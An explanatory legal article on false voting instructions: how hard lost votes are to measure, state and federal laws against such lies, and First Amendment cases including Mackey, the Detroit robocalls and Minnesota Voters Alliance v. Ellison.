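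The number of calls in Guelph is another reason for caution. For about 6,700 calls to keep 2,500 people from voting, more than one in three would have had to succeed, a very high rate for a recorded message, unless a single call often misled a whole household. Such calls may also have been much rarer outside Guelph. In April 2014 Canada's elections commissioner, who enforces federal election law, reported too little evidence that anyone had set out to misdirect voters in other ridings. The Federal Court had concluded otherwise about six of them, but it only had to decide whether fraud was more likely than not, while the commissioner was looking for grounds to prosecute.

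The study suggests that false instructions may reduce turnout. Three points is probably too high an estimate of the effect of the false polling-place calls alone.

### Why lost votes are hard to count

A controlled experiment would avoid most of these problems, but it would be unethical to give real voters a false election date to see how many stay home. Barton (2012) came close by holding a mock election at the same time as a real one, and found that false information about when the mock election took place reduced turnout in it. Because the experimenter controlled who received the false information, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than the Canadian study, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real election. Missing a mock election matters little to participants, so they have less reason to check the date, and no county office or local news station is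 broadcasting the correct one.

In real elections, the number of people affected is usually too small to detect in the results. If a false text reaches 2,000 people in a county with 500,000 registered voters and keeps one in 20 recipients from voting, the county loses 100 votes, or 0.02 percentage points of turnout. Turnout can move by several points between elections because of the candidates or the weather, so a researcher couldn't detect the loss from the county total, even though 100 votes could decide a school board race.

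Complaints are a poor measure of how many people a false message fools, because they come mostly from people who saw through it. A voter who wrongly believes that the election is on Wednesday has nothing to report until then, and may be too embarrassed to tell anyone afterwards. The reports from Fulton County came from people who were suspicious enough to ask about the texts, so they are weak evidence of how many others were fooled.

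The number of responses to a false message is also a poor measure of how many people it stopped from voting. People texted the code in the posts that led to Douglass Mackey's prosecution from at least 4,900 phone numbers, but some may have been curious or joking, and others may have later voted in person.

Quick corrections make measurement harder still. When a county warns voters within hours, some people who believed the message learn the truth in time to vote, so a low number of lost votes could mean either that the message was harmless or that the warning worked.

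Better evidence is possible in the United States, where states keep records of who voted. Investigators would first need the list of phone numbers that received a false text, which usually means finding the sender or the company that delivered the messages, as investigators did in Guelph. They could then match the numbers to the voting records and compare the recipients' turnout with that of similar people nearby. They would need to allow for how the sender chose the targets, since a sender who picked infrequent voters would make the text look more damaging than it was.

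## Which laws forbid it, and what must a prosecutor prove?

About a dozen US states have laws aimed at false statements about when, where or how to vote, but no federal statute specifically addresses them. Under a typical state law, a prosecutor must prove that the statement was false and that the speaker knew this and meant to keep someone from voting. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone lost a vote, which would usually be very hard. The main difficulties are finding the speaker and proving what they knew and intended.

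### Minnesota's law, element by element

Suppose that on October 20, 2026, a campaign worker in Minnesota texts 500 supporters of a rival candidate, falsely telling them that their polling place has moved to a school. The state could prosecute the worker under section 211B.075 of its election law, which opponents have challenged on free speech grounds.

The message concerns the place of an election, which is one of the subjects Minnesota's law names. The law's non-exhaustive list also includes threats to physical safety associated with voting, so a false bomb warning could qualify too.

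The information must be "materially false". Section 211B.075 does not define the phrase, but lawyers generally call a falsehood material if it could affect what the listener does. For example, a false statement that sends voters to the wrong school is material, but a misspelling of the right school's name normally is not.

The worker must also know that the address is wrong. Someone who copied it from an old list without checking has not broken this law. Even a worker who suspected the list was out of date might escape conviction, because the law requires knowledge and does not mention recklessness.

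Besides knowing that the information is false, the worker must intend to "impede or prevent" another person from voting. A person who sends friends a fake election date as an obvious joke knows that it is false but does not mean to keep them from voting. The word "impede" makes intent somewhat easier to prove than "prevent" alone would, because a worker who hoped to send people on a long detour meant to impede them even if they could still vote afterwards.

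The law applies only within 60 days of an election. For the election of November 3, 2026, that period began on September 4, so the same text message sent in August would have fallen outside it. The time limit confines the law to a small part of the political year, but it also excludes early lies about registration.

Paying a company to send the texts would not protect the worker, because the law covers anyone who causes false information to be transmitted "by any means". A consultant who knowingly helped plan the scheme could also be liable for damages.

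A violation is a gross misdemeanor. The Minnesota Secretary of State lists a maximum penalty of a $3,000 fine and 364 days in jail for another gross misdemeanor, under a related law that protects election officials.

The attorney general, a county attorney or anyone the violation injures may also sue. They can ask a judge to stop the messages if there is a reasonable basis to believe someone is breaking the law or intends to. They have two years to seek damages, and the court may add a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. If a court treated each of the 500 texts as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $500,000, far more than the criminal fine.

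Minnesota also has an older law, section 204C.035, with no 60-day limit. The Minnesota Legislature's *Deceptive Practices in Elections* (2015) makes it a gross misdemeanor to "knowingly deceive another person" about the time, place or manner of an election, or about voter eligibility, with intent to prevent that person from voting. Counsel Stack's *Deceptive Practices in Elections* (2026) still lists it as current law. A prosecutor could use it against a text sent in August. But the word "deceive" suggests that somebody must have believed the message, whereas sending it is enough under section 211B.075.

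### How other states' laws differ

The table compares section 211B.075 with four laws from other states.

| Law | Subjects | Must the speaker know the statement is false? | Must the speaker mean to interfere with voting? | Time limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, section 211B.075 | Open list, including time, place, manner and eligibility | Yes | Yes | Within 60 days of an election | Gross misdemeanor, plus civil penalties |
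| Virginia | Closed list, including date, time, place and registration status | Yes | Yes | None | Class 1 misdemeanor |
| Kansas | Any false information | Not stated | Yes | None | Felony |
| Hawaii, election fraud | Time, date, place or means of voting | Probably | Yes | None | Criminal penalties |
| Hawaii, advertisements | Time, date, place or means of voting | No | No | None | Usually a fine of up to $25 per advertisement |

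Virginia's law protects only registered voters. It does not prohibit falsely telling an unregistered citizen that registration has closed, even though the lie may keep that citizen from voting. Unlike Minnesota's section, it also specifies where a prosecutor may bring the case, which can be either where the sender was or where the voter received the message. This is useful when a call crosses county lines.

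A Virginia voter who receives the falsehood may ask a court to order the sender to stop. A voter who wins such a case may recover attorney fees but not damages. The state's attorney general can also sue, under the Code of Virginia's *Civil actions by Attorney General*, when a violation of election law has affected voters' rights.

Kansas has the broadest wording of the five and classifies the offense most severely. *Intimidation of voters* (Kansas Legislature, 2024) makes it a felony to transmit false information "intended to keep one or more voters from casting a ballot", or from applying for or returning an advance ballot. The law doesn't limit what the false information can be about, so a false report that a candidate has died could qualify if the sender meant to keep that candidate's supporters at home, even though it gives no false voting instruction.

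The Kansas law also does not expressly require the speaker to know that the information is false. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that her brother's old conviction bars him from voting, and she texts him to stay home so that he won't get into trouble. Her information is false and she intends to keep him from voting, so under a literal reading of the law she has committed a felony. A court might avoid this result by reading a knowledge requirement into the law. The Minnesota and Virginia laws include that requirement expressly.

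Hawaii has separate laws for carelessness and fraud. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Advertisements* forbids any advertisement that contains false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, whatever its sponsor knew or intended. The fine is at most $25 for each advertisement and $5,000 in total, although a noncandidate committee, such as an outside group that spends money on elections, pays at least $150 for each one. A fine of $25 or less is better suited to a careless mistake than to deliberate deception.

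For serious cases, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Election frauds* covers a person who "knowingly" publishes false information about when, where or how to vote with the purpose of interfering with voting. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the person must know that the information is false or only that they are publishing it. Ardia, Ringel and Scatterday (2021), in *State Regulation of Election-Related Speech in the U.S.*, found the same flaw in several laws on ballot measures. Hawaii's purpose requirement makes an honest mistake hard to prosecute under either reading.

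Small differences in wording can determine which voters and which false claims a law covers. Missouri's law, as Ardia and colleagues quoted it, covers false information given to keep someone from "going to the polls". That wording does not clearly protect a mail voter who is given a false deadline for returning a ballot. California's law covers fraudulently telling eligible people that they cannot vote, or registered people that they are not registered, but it does not cover giving voters a false election date.

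Some states, including Montana and Tennessee, prohibit "misleading" information as well as false statements. Ardia and Ringel cited Hasen's example of a message telling people to bring identification to the polls in a state that does not require it. The message is an instruction and contains no false statement, but some voters without identification may conclude that they should stay home. If a prosecutor called it misleading, the sender could argue that it was harmless advice. Minnesota's law avoids most of this argument by requiring materially false information, but it also leaves more room to deceive voters without saying anything false.

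### Why counts of these laws differ

The Movement Advancement Project counts 12 states, which contain 33% of the country's voting-eligible population, but its state-by-state list from September 2023 has 11. Ardia and colleagues counted 13 states with laws on false statements about voting requirements or procedures in 2021. The counts do not cover the same states.

Ten states are on both the 2021 and 2023 lists: California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Montana, New Mexico, Tennessee and Virginia. Ardia and colleagues added New York, Oklahoma and Rhode Island. New York's law forbids any act intended to hinder eligible people from registering or voting, but doesn't mention false information. Rhode Island's law concerns false instructions for using machine-counted ballots. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to count such laws.

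The Movement Advancement Project added Pennsylvania to the count based on a state agency's guidance. It defines these laws as ones against knowingly spreading false information, but for Hawaii it cited the advertising rule, which has no knowledge requirement. Hawaii still belongs in the count because of its separate election-fraud law.

Kansas is on neither list, even though its law forbids sending false information to keep people from voting. Ardia and Ringel classified the law as an intimidation law, in line with its title. Adding Kansas to the states on the two lists would bring the total to 15. Including states whose courts apply a general intimidation law to lies about voting procedure would add Michigan, for a total of 16.

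Ardia and colleagues counted more than 125 individual statutes on all kinds of election speech. They included laws against lying about candidates, ballot measures and endorsements, as well as general laws against intimidation and fraud. On that broad definition, 48 states and the District of Columbia regulate election speech in some way, but this does not mean that 48 states forbid giving voters a false date.

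All 13 states with laws against false statements about voting procedure had at least one that required the speaker to know the statement was false or to act recklessly. Nine also required intent to interfere with an election. Connecticut and Hawaii also had rules with no knowledge requirement, though Connecticut's covered only misstatements about who may vote by absentee ballot.

Most of these laws predate the current concern about AI. The Movement Advancement Project dates eight of the 11 on its list to 2010 or earlier, starting with Montana's in 1989. Legislators wrote many of them with flyers and phone calls in mind, but phrases such as "by any means" also cover text messages and chatbot output that someone sends to voters. Virginia last amended its law in 2021, and that version was still in force in July 2026. The main new proposal of 2025 came from Congress.

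### The federal gap

Federal prosecutors have relied on section 241 of title 18 of the US Code, a conspiracy law that goes back to the Enforcement Act of 1870. *Lawfare* explains that Congress passed the act in response to white supremacist violence in the former Confederate states, so that the federal government could prosecute private individuals who kept Black Americans from taking part in politics.

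Section 241 applies when two or more people "conspire to injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" someone in exercising a right under the Constitution or federal law. The maximum sentence is normally ten years in prison, according to Justia's *Conspiracy against rights* (2021). The section does not mention elections, dates or false information. To apply it to false voting instructions, a prosecutor must show that at least two people agreed to the plan and persuade a court that tricking someone out of a vote "injures" them in exercising a right.

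The Justice Department has long held that section 241 covers disinformation about voting. In 2012 Republican Senator Chuck Grassley quoted the department's manual on election crimes, which applied the section to false information about election dates, voting hours, precincts and voter qualifications, and asked why Congress needed another law. Flanagan (2012), in *Responses for the Record from Ms. Jenny Rose Flanagan*, answered for the advocacy group Common Cause that a new law would clarify the existing rules and require the government to correct false information.

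Grassley was right that federal law already covered some of this conduct, but section 241 leaves a large gap because it requires a conspiracy. It doesn't cover someone who sends a false election date alone, though two people who agree to spread one can face up to ten years in prison. Douglass Mackey's successful appeal in 2025 made this gap more obvious.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to close this gap since the 2000s. Senators Barack Obama and Charles Schumer introduced a bill in January 2007, and the House passed a companion version by voice vote that June. *House Passes Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act* (2007), from the Office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, said the bill would make voter deception a crime "for the first time". Some states had already made it a crime, so the claim was true at most of federal laws that named the conduct.

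The version of the offense in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2007* (2007) carried up to five years in prison. It applied only if the speaker knew the information was false and intended to prevent someone from voting. It covered false information about the time, place and manner of federal elections, about voter eligibility, and about whether a person or organization had endorsed a candidate. The endorsement part went beyond voting procedure, since a false endorsement usually affects whom people vote for.

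The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2007* (2007) records the dispute over the bill. Richard Briffault, a Columbia law professor, testified that the bill required more proof than the Constitution did, because it exempted even reckless mistakes. William Canfield, a lawyer who opposed the bill, called it unnecessary and too broad, and objected to letting private individuals sue. The committee removed that right to sue before approving the bill.

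Republican Senator Orrin Hatch proposed an amendment to also cover false information meant to help ineligible people vote, such as a message telling noncitizens they could vote. The committee rejected it ten to nine, with all Democrats against and all Republicans in favor.

Neither chamber's bill became law, and a later version was before the Senate when Grassley asked his questions in 2012. Senator Angela Alsobrooks, a Maryland Democrat, introduced the latest one as the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2025* (2025). Under its main criminal provision, a person would commit an offense by doing all of the following within 60 days before a federal election:

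- communicating information, causing someone else to communicate it, or producing it for that purpose;
- making it about the time or place of the election, or about who may vote, including legal penalties for voting and a voter's registration status;
- knowing that it is materially false; and
- intending to impede or prevent another person from voting.

The maximum sentence would be one year, much less than under the 2007 bill or section 241. But the offense would not require a conspiracy, so a prosecutor could charge one person acting alone. The offense would also cover a lie that police will arrest voters with unpaid fines, because it concerns a legal penalty associated with voting.

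The bill's civil provision, which lets people ask a court to stop a deception, covers the "time, place, or manner" of an election, but its criminal provision leaves out "manner". Yet the bill's introduction cites the reversal of Mackey's conviction as a reason to change the law, and the posts in that case misled voters about how to vote, telling them they could do so by text message. Unless "manner" is added, prosecutors would have to argue that such a post concerned the place of voting, or use another part of the bill that forbids "corruptly" hindering a person from voting.

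The civil part would also forbid a person to use an AI system to produce information on these subjects within 60 days of a federal election, if the person intends both to produce false information and to keep someone from voting. The clause would not cover a company whose chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline by mistake, because the company would have neither intention.

The bill would require the US attorney general to publish accurate information if state and local officials did not adequately correct a false message. This duty may help voters more than the criminal penalty, because a correction, unlike a trial, can reach them before the polls close. It would also give a political appointee a role in telling the public when, where and how to vote. The bill therefore limits the correction to necessary facts and forbids designing it to favor a candidate or party.

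The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on September 18, 2025, according to LegiScan's *Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2025* (2025). LegiScan shows that the House version had gone to the House Judiciary Committee on August 5. Both bills were still in committee at the end of August 2026, and all their sponsors were Democrats. Unless Congress passes one of them before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation.

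Even if it passed, the bill would cover only elections with a federal office on the ballot. State law would govern a lie about the date of a separate mayoral election, and most states have no law specifically against such lies.

### Germany's focus on the deceived voter

Section 108a of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime to deceive someone into misunderstanding what they are voting for, or into not voting or casting an invalid vote against their will. The penalty is up to two years in prison or a fine.

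The Minnesota campaign worker could be guilty even if nobody opened any of the 500 texts. If the worker had sent them in Germany, a prosecutor trying to prove the completed offense would have to show that at least one recipient believed the message and lost a vote because of it.

Section 108a also punishes attempts, which narrows the practical difference. A German prosecutor who cannot find a deceived voter can still charge the sender with trying to deceive one. But the prosecutor must then prove what the sender intended, which is also the hard part of an American case.

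The German section defines the offense by how the deception affects a vote, so it does not need to list dates, places and methods. A lie about a candidate that changes someone's mind does not easily fit that definition. Australian law similarly distinguishes casting a vote from deciding whom to vote for.

### Few prosecutions

State laws on election speech were "mostly unenforced so far" when Ardia and colleagues reviewed them in 2021. That description covers all 125 or more statutes, so it does not show how often lies about voting procedure are prosecuted. The Michigan robocall case is a well-known exception.

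Federal cases are rare too. *Conspiracy against rights*, from TRAC, a project that collects data on federal prosecutions, shows three convictions under section 241 for fiscal year 2026. The section covers conspiracies against many kinds of rights, so those three may not have involved voting. In its cost estimate for the 2007 bill, the Congressional Budget Office expected relatively few offenders and less than $500,000 a year in spending.

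Even if prosecutions are rare, the laws may be useful because they may deter people who would otherwise send false messages. This effect is hard to measure, since messages that were never sent can't easily be counted. But deterrence depends on some chance of being caught, and the sender of an anonymous text may reasonably think that chance is low.

Prosecutors also have reason to wait. The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted federal investigators to delay their inquiries until after an election in most cases, so that the inquiries would not themselves discourage voting. Civil suits can move faster, but they require a defendant. A Virginia voter who gets a false text on Election Day can ask a judge for an order against the sender, but will seldom know who sent it.

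## Can the law punish it without punishing political speech?

American governments can probably punish a deliberate lie about when, where or how to vote, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on a conviction for one. It said in a 2018 footnote that states may ban such messages, and lower courts have since disagreed about what the footnote allows. Michigan's highest court relied on the footnote in 2024 to approve a narrow ban. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Minnesota could not apply its law to a group that disputes who may vote. The ruling protects only that group, but parts of its reasoning would also help someone who lies about the date of an election.

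### Why the Constitution protects some lies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts have long let governments punish a few kinds of speech anyway, including fraud, defamation and threats of violence. In *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case on military honors, the Supreme Court decided that lies in general are not among them.

The defendant had falsely claimed to hold the Congressional Medal of Honor. He won, even though his claim was as easy to check as an election date. Six justices voted to strike down the law. Four wrote that open debate will always contain some false statements. The other two, in a separate opinion, wanted to weigh the harm a lie causes against the speech a law suppresses, and to ask whether a milder measure would work. The four suggested one such measure, a public database of medal recipients.

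Under *Alvarez*, a state may not punish a false voting date merely because it is false and easy to check. But the justices accepted that a government may punish lies that cause a harm the law already recognizes, such as the loss of money to fraud. The military honors law in that case required neither such a harm nor an intent to cause one. A law that covers only people who mean to keep others from voting is much narrower. Whether it is narrow enough depends partly on whether a lost vote, or an attempt to cause one, counts as such a harm.

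The Court came closer to an answer in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018). It struck down Minnesota's ban on political clothing and badges in polling places, which the state had applied to the "Please I.D. Me" buttons, because the ban gave election workers no sensible way to decide what was political. But the Court said in a footnote that a state "may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures".

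The footnote's wording is broad. "Mislead" can cover a message that contains no false statement, and "requirements" can include the rules on who may vote. But nobody in the case faced punishment for lying, so the footnote was a passing remark, and the justices did not explain how it fits with *Alvarez*.

### The vote-by-text case

The prosecution of Douglass Mackey gave the courts a chance to settle the question. Mackey's Twitter account, "Ricky Vaughn," had 51,000 followers by September 2016, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Mackey* (2025). On November 1, a week before the presidential election, he posted an image telling Clinton supporters to vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925. He posted a Spanish version just after midnight and shared another user's version the same day.

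A jury convicted Mackey in March 2023, after first telling the judge that it could not agree, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ordered his acquittal on July 9, 2025. Section 241 covers only conspiracies, so prosecutors had to show that he had agreed with others to keep voters from voting.

Prosecutors argued that Mackey had joined a plan in the "War Room", a private Twitter group whose members discussed how to make such images more believable. They discussed the plan in 12 messages, in a group that received more than 600 a day. Mackey belonged to the group but had posted nothing there for two weeks, and prosecutors had no direct evidence that he had read the 12 messages. They accepted that he had downloaded his two images from 4chan, a public message board where similar ones were circulating. The judges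 concluded that he could just as easily have acted alone.

The judges did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the posts. They assumed, without deciding, that section 241 covers lies about how to vote. If two people openly agreed to post the same images before the next election, neither they nor a prosecutor could learn from this ruling whether they had committed a crime.

The case also shows how hard it is to find a victim. About 5,000 people texted the code. The Clinton campaign had alerted its text-message supplier on October 29, and by November 2 the company that controlled the code was automatically replying that the advertisements did not come from the campaign. About 98% of the people who texted received this reply, so roughly 100 did not. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting. Raju and Chen (2024), in *Threading the Needle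 in United States v. Mackey*, wrote that thousands of people had tried to vote by text, but the court's account shows only that they sent a message.

### The Hasen and Volokh briefs

Raju and Chen worked on the brief that Richard Hasen filed in support of the prosecution. Hasen argued that the word "injure" in section 241 should mean what it means in tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. The Supreme Court had read a similar word in an 1871 law that way in *Haddle v. Garrison*, and courts have treated the deliberate denial of a vote as a tort for more than 300 years.

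Punching someone is a tort, but under this reading a plan to do it violates section 241 only if the attackers intend to interfere with a federal right, for example by keeping the victim from voting. A lie about a candidate doesn't take away anyone's vote, so the law would not cover it.

Mackey and his supporters, including Eugene Volokh, answered that section 241 does not list which lies it forbids. If tricking people about how to vote "injures" them, they argued, a prosecutor could say the same about a lie that persuades them to stay home or choose another candidate. They wanted Congress to pass a narrower law before anyone faced prison for posting such a trick.

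Hasen and Volokh filed opposing briefs, but both accept that a narrow law against lies about voting mechanics could be constitutional. They disagreed over whether section 241 is such a law. Hasen's history supports treating a stolen vote as a legal injury, but the English case of 1703 concerned an official who refused to accept a man's vote, not a stranger who sent a false text. Volokh's side has the better argument about fair warning, because people deciding what to post could read all of section 241 without learning that it applied to them.

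### The Detroit robocalls

Michigan's courts faced this question in a robocall case. In August 2020 Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl sent a recorded call to nearly 12,000 people with Detroit phone numbers, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025). The recording said that police would use mail voters' personal details to pursue old warrants, that credit card companies would use them to collect debts, and that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted the records to track people for mandatory vaccines.

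The call made claims that could deter people from voting, but it did not give a false date, place or method. The case therefore tested how far a ban on lies about voting procedure can extend.

The evidence of intent was unusually good. *People v Burkman* (Letica, 2024) describes emails in which Burkman and Wohl discussed how to "hijack" the election and Wohl proposed sending the call "to black neighborhoods" in seven cities. Burkman later told reporters that they had nothing to do with the call.

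Michigan charged the callers under a law with roots in the 1840s. It forbids people to influence or deter voters by "bribery, menace, or other corrupt means or device", and does not mention false information. In *People v Burkman* (2024), Chief Justice Clement wrote for five of the seven justices that the call was not a "menace", because the callers said that other people would do the harm, but that it could be a "corrupt means".

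That phrase was the constitutional problem, because it could also make it a felony to post a lie about a candidate. The court narrowed the phrase instead of striking it down. When a charge rests on speech alone, prosecutors must now show that the speech was intentionally false and related to voting requirements or procedures, and that the speaker was trying to deter or influence a vote.

Clement rejected the argument, which federal prosecutors also used against Mackey, that such lies lose protection because they are part of a crime. If banning speech were enough to make it punishable, legislators could remove its protection whenever they liked. She relied instead on the states' power over the time, place and manner of elections and on the *Mansky* footnote. She wrote that deliberate lies about voting rules serve no purpose "other than defrauding electors". Her test does not require anyone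 to have believed the lie. Derrick Thomas, a retired Detroit firefighter who received the call, took it to a local radio station and voted by mail anyway.

### Is a warning about debt collectors a voting procedure?

The case went back to Michigan's Court of Appeals, which had to decide whether warnings about warrants and debts were related to voting procedures. In December 2024 the court ruled two to one that the prosecution could continue. Redford (2024), in *People v Burkman*, disagreed with the majority on this point. He reasoned that a procedure is the series of steps by which people vote, so a false deadline for returning an absentee ballot would count, but what a debt collector does with voter records is a consequence of voting. In his view, the majority treated the consequences as a step in the procedure.

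Redford's reading of "procedure" is better, because a police search for old warrants is not a step in mailing a ballot. The words "related to" give the majority some support. But if every alleged consequence of voting by mail counts as related to procedure, the ban covers much of the ordinary argument about mail voting. Redford asked whether it would cover "Do not vote by absentee ballot, it is rigged."

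The call was also harder to prove false than a wrong date would be. Khyla Craine, a state election lawyer, testified that its claims were untrue. She also said that police forces and creditors could buy the public part of the voter file, though she knew of none that had. A claim that they "will" use it is a prediction, which can't be checked against an official calendar as a date can.

According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024), the majority cited the men's lies about sending the calls as evidence that they knew the claims were false. Those lies suggest that the men knew they were doing something wrong, but not necessarily that they knew each claim was untrue. The evidence was enough at that stage because prosecutors needed only probable cause, a much lower standard than at trial.

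No trial took place. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear another appeal in June 2025 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Michigan Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal in Burkman and Wohl*, 2025). Burkman and Wohl then pleaded no contest to four felonies, which means they accepted punishment without admitting guilt (Michigan Public, 2025). On December 1, 2025, a judge sentenced each of them to one year of probation under an agreement that did not involve the attorney general's office.

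Other courts imposed more practical penalties for similar calls. A federal court ordered the men to make new calls correcting the false claims, an Ohio judge required them to spend 500 hours registering voters, and a settlement in New York cost them more than $1 million, as Michigan Public reported.

### Minnesota's dispute over who may vote

The Minnesota case began with a real disagreement about the law. A state statute gives people with felony convictions the right to vote "during any period when the individual is not incarcerated for the offense", but the state constitution bars them from voting "unless restored to civil rights". Volokh quoted both texts in Reason on the day of the appeals court's ruling.

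The Minnesota Voters Alliance, which campaigns on election integrity, thinks the constitution overrides the statute. It believes people who have left prison but remain on supervised release have not regained their civil rights and cannot vote. The group asked the state courts to strike down the statute. In 2024 Minnesota's supreme court rejected the challenge because the group's members lacked standing (the right to bring the case), so it did not decide whether the statute was constitutional.

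The group wanted to keep telling the public that these people could not vote. It feared prosecution under section 211B.075, the state's ban on knowingly false voting information, so it sued the state attorney general, Keith Ellison, and the Anoka County attorney in federal court. Anoka County countersued for damages and an order to stop the group from breaking the law.

In 2024 a federal district court sided with the state, dismissing Minnesota Voters Alliance's complaint and refusing a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. The group appealed and filed its *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Principal Brief* (2024) with the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota.

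On August 20, 2026, three Eighth Circuit judges unanimously ordered the injunction. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Judge Stras (2026) first rejected the state's distinction between saying who should be able to vote, which the state agreed was protected speech, and saying who is able to vote, which it called a plain matter of fact. The group could cite the constitution, and the state could cite the statute. Stras wrote that each text was a fact but that what followed from it was an opinion, and that the government could not endorse one opinion and make the other a crime.

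Stras did not think the *Mansky* footnote changed this. In it, the Supreme Court had said that a state "may" ban misleading messages about voting, but he did not take that to mean a state always can. Clement had cited the same footnote two years earlier to support Michigan's narrowed rule.

### Reliance as a constitutional issue

Minnesota compared its law to a ban on fraud, and the First Amendment does not protect fraud. Stras answered that fraud normally requires reliance, meaning that someone believed the lie and acted on it to their own loss. Section 211B.075 applies even if every recipient deletes the message, so he concluded that it does not require the harm that makes fraud punishable.

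Stras accepted that other harms can replace reliance. The Eighth Circuit had earlier let Iowa punish people who lied to get into farm facilities, because entering under false pretenses is a form of trespass. But Stras found no long tradition of treating lies about voting this way, and cited the Supreme Court's statement in 1900 that the American system of elections was unknown to the old English common law.

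Hasen's brief in Mackey's case offers an answer to the historical point. If courts have let people sue over a stolen vote since 1703, the law has long recognized losing a vote as a harm. This argument helps Minnesota less, because those lawsuits concerned people who had lost a vote, while section 211B.075 also punishes failed attempts.

Requiring proof that a voter relied on the false information would make most such laws very hard to enforce. Prosecutors in Mackey's case did not identify anyone he had tricked, and Thomas voted despite the Detroit call. The requirement would also have an odd result, since the faster officials corrected a false polling place, the less likely the sender would be to face punishment.

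Many laws punish lies even when they fool nobody. A witness can commit perjury even if no juror believes the testimony. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors in mail and wire fraud cases do not have to prove that a victim relied on the lie. Stras did not discuss that decision. His reasoning fits civil fraud suits, where a victim must have suffered a loss to recover damages, better than crimes based on a scheme or an attempt.

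Because of the lack of reliance, Minnesota could not place its law among the traditional exceptions and had to satisfy strict scrutiny, but that alone did not decide the case.

### How Minnesota's law failed strict scrutiny

Strict scrutiny applied because officials have to read a message to know whether section 211B.075 covers it. Under this test, a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that requires. Stras was willing to assume that protecting voters from confusion is a compelling interest, but he found that the law restricted both too much speech and too little.

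The law restricted too much because the state could have corrected what the group said instead of threatening to punish it. Corrections officials have contact details for everyone on supervised release, so they could call, text or email each person, or have parole officers explain the rule at regular meetings. Stras also objected that anyone "injured" by a violation could sue, which would let political opponents take the group to court.

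The law restricted too little because it did not cover lies that encourage illegal voting. An advertisement saying that 16-year-olds may vote would not break the law, although such a lie could also damage an election. Senator Hatch had tried to close the same gap in the 2007 federal bill.

The judges rejected one of the group's arguments, that words such as "impede" and "interfere" are too vague for people to know what the law forbids. Stras replied that a person of ordinary intelligence can understand them.

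### Orders that stop speech in advance

Section 211B.075 also lets a judge "prevent or restrain" a violation before it happens. Lawyers call such an order a prior restraint, and courts distrust it more than punishment afterward because the public never hears the speech. Stras thought the law's "reasonable basis" standard was too weak to restrain judges.

The law's 60-day window made the problem worse. A temporary order in October could silence a group until after the vote, even if a judge later decided that the group had done nothing wrong. Stras also saw nothing in the law that limited how long an order could last.

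This part of the ruling is the most persuasive. It also raises a problem for the 2025 federal bill, which would let people ask a court to stop a deception. An order against resending a text that a judge has already found false would be easier to defend than one based on a guess about what someone will say.

### Whom the injunction protects

The injunction protects only the Minnesota Voters Alliance and its members, including Mary Amlaw and Tim Kirk, whom Stras counted as part of the Alliance. Another group that makes the same claim about felons would have to bring its own case or raise the ruling as a defense. The only defendants are the attorney general and one county attorney, so the order would not normally bind prosecutors in other counties.

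The ruling is also preliminary. Stras noted that judges at this stage make "an educated guess" about who will win. The case now returns to the district court, which must also consider the law's separate bans on intimidating voters and interfering with voting. Either side had until September 3 to ask the Eighth Circuit to rehear the case, unless the court extended the deadline. No report of a request seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

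The Eighth Circuit's reasoning binds federal trial courts in seven states, including Missouri, which has its own law on false voting information. Minnesota's state courts do not have to follow it. The case did not involve the older Minnesota law, section 204C.035, which requires that the speaker "deceive" someone. That requirement may help the law survive an objection about reliance.

### Was the ruling right?

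The result is easier to defend than some of the reasoning. Minnesota's highest court had not decided whether the constitution or the statute controlled, yet officials wanted to treat their own answer as the truth. If the group is right about the constitution, the state would have been punishing people for describing the law correctly, which is the danger that opponents of laws against election lies have always warned about.

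Minnesota can fairly reply that its law covers only information that the speaker "knows to be materially false", and the group believes what it says. A sincere speaker should have nothing to fear, and the judges could have ruled for the group on that narrow ground. But Anoka County had already brought a claim against the group, and the state argued throughout the case that the First Amendment did not protect the group's statements. A speaker who has to prove sincerity in court may win only after months of legal bills.

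Stras's comparison with *Alvarez* is weaker. He wrote that Minnesota's law, like the law on military honors in that case, bans a false statement "made at any time" and "in any place". But section 211B.075 applies only within 60 days of an election and only to people who intend to impede or prevent voting. Stras himself relied on the 60-day limit when he criticized orders issued in advance.

The ruling does not decide whether someone can be punished for sending out a false election date. The table shows how the ruling's main objections apply to that case.

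| Objection | "People on supervised release cannot vote" | "The election is on Wednesday" |
|---|---|---|
| The state is taking sides in a real legal dispute | Yes | No |
| The state could correct the claim instead | Yes, it knows whom to contact | Often not in time, and it may not know who received the message |
| Private opponents could sue the speaker | Yes | Yes |
| The law ignores lies that encourage illegal voting | Yes | Yes |
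| A judge could forbid the speech in advance | Yes | Yes |
| The law requires no reliance | Yes | Yes |

Only the first two objections depend on what the speaker said, and they are much weaker against a false date. The warnings to people who texted Mackey's code show that a correction can work when one company controls the channel. A county that learns of a false text at 4 p.m. on Election Day has no similar way to reach everyone who received it.

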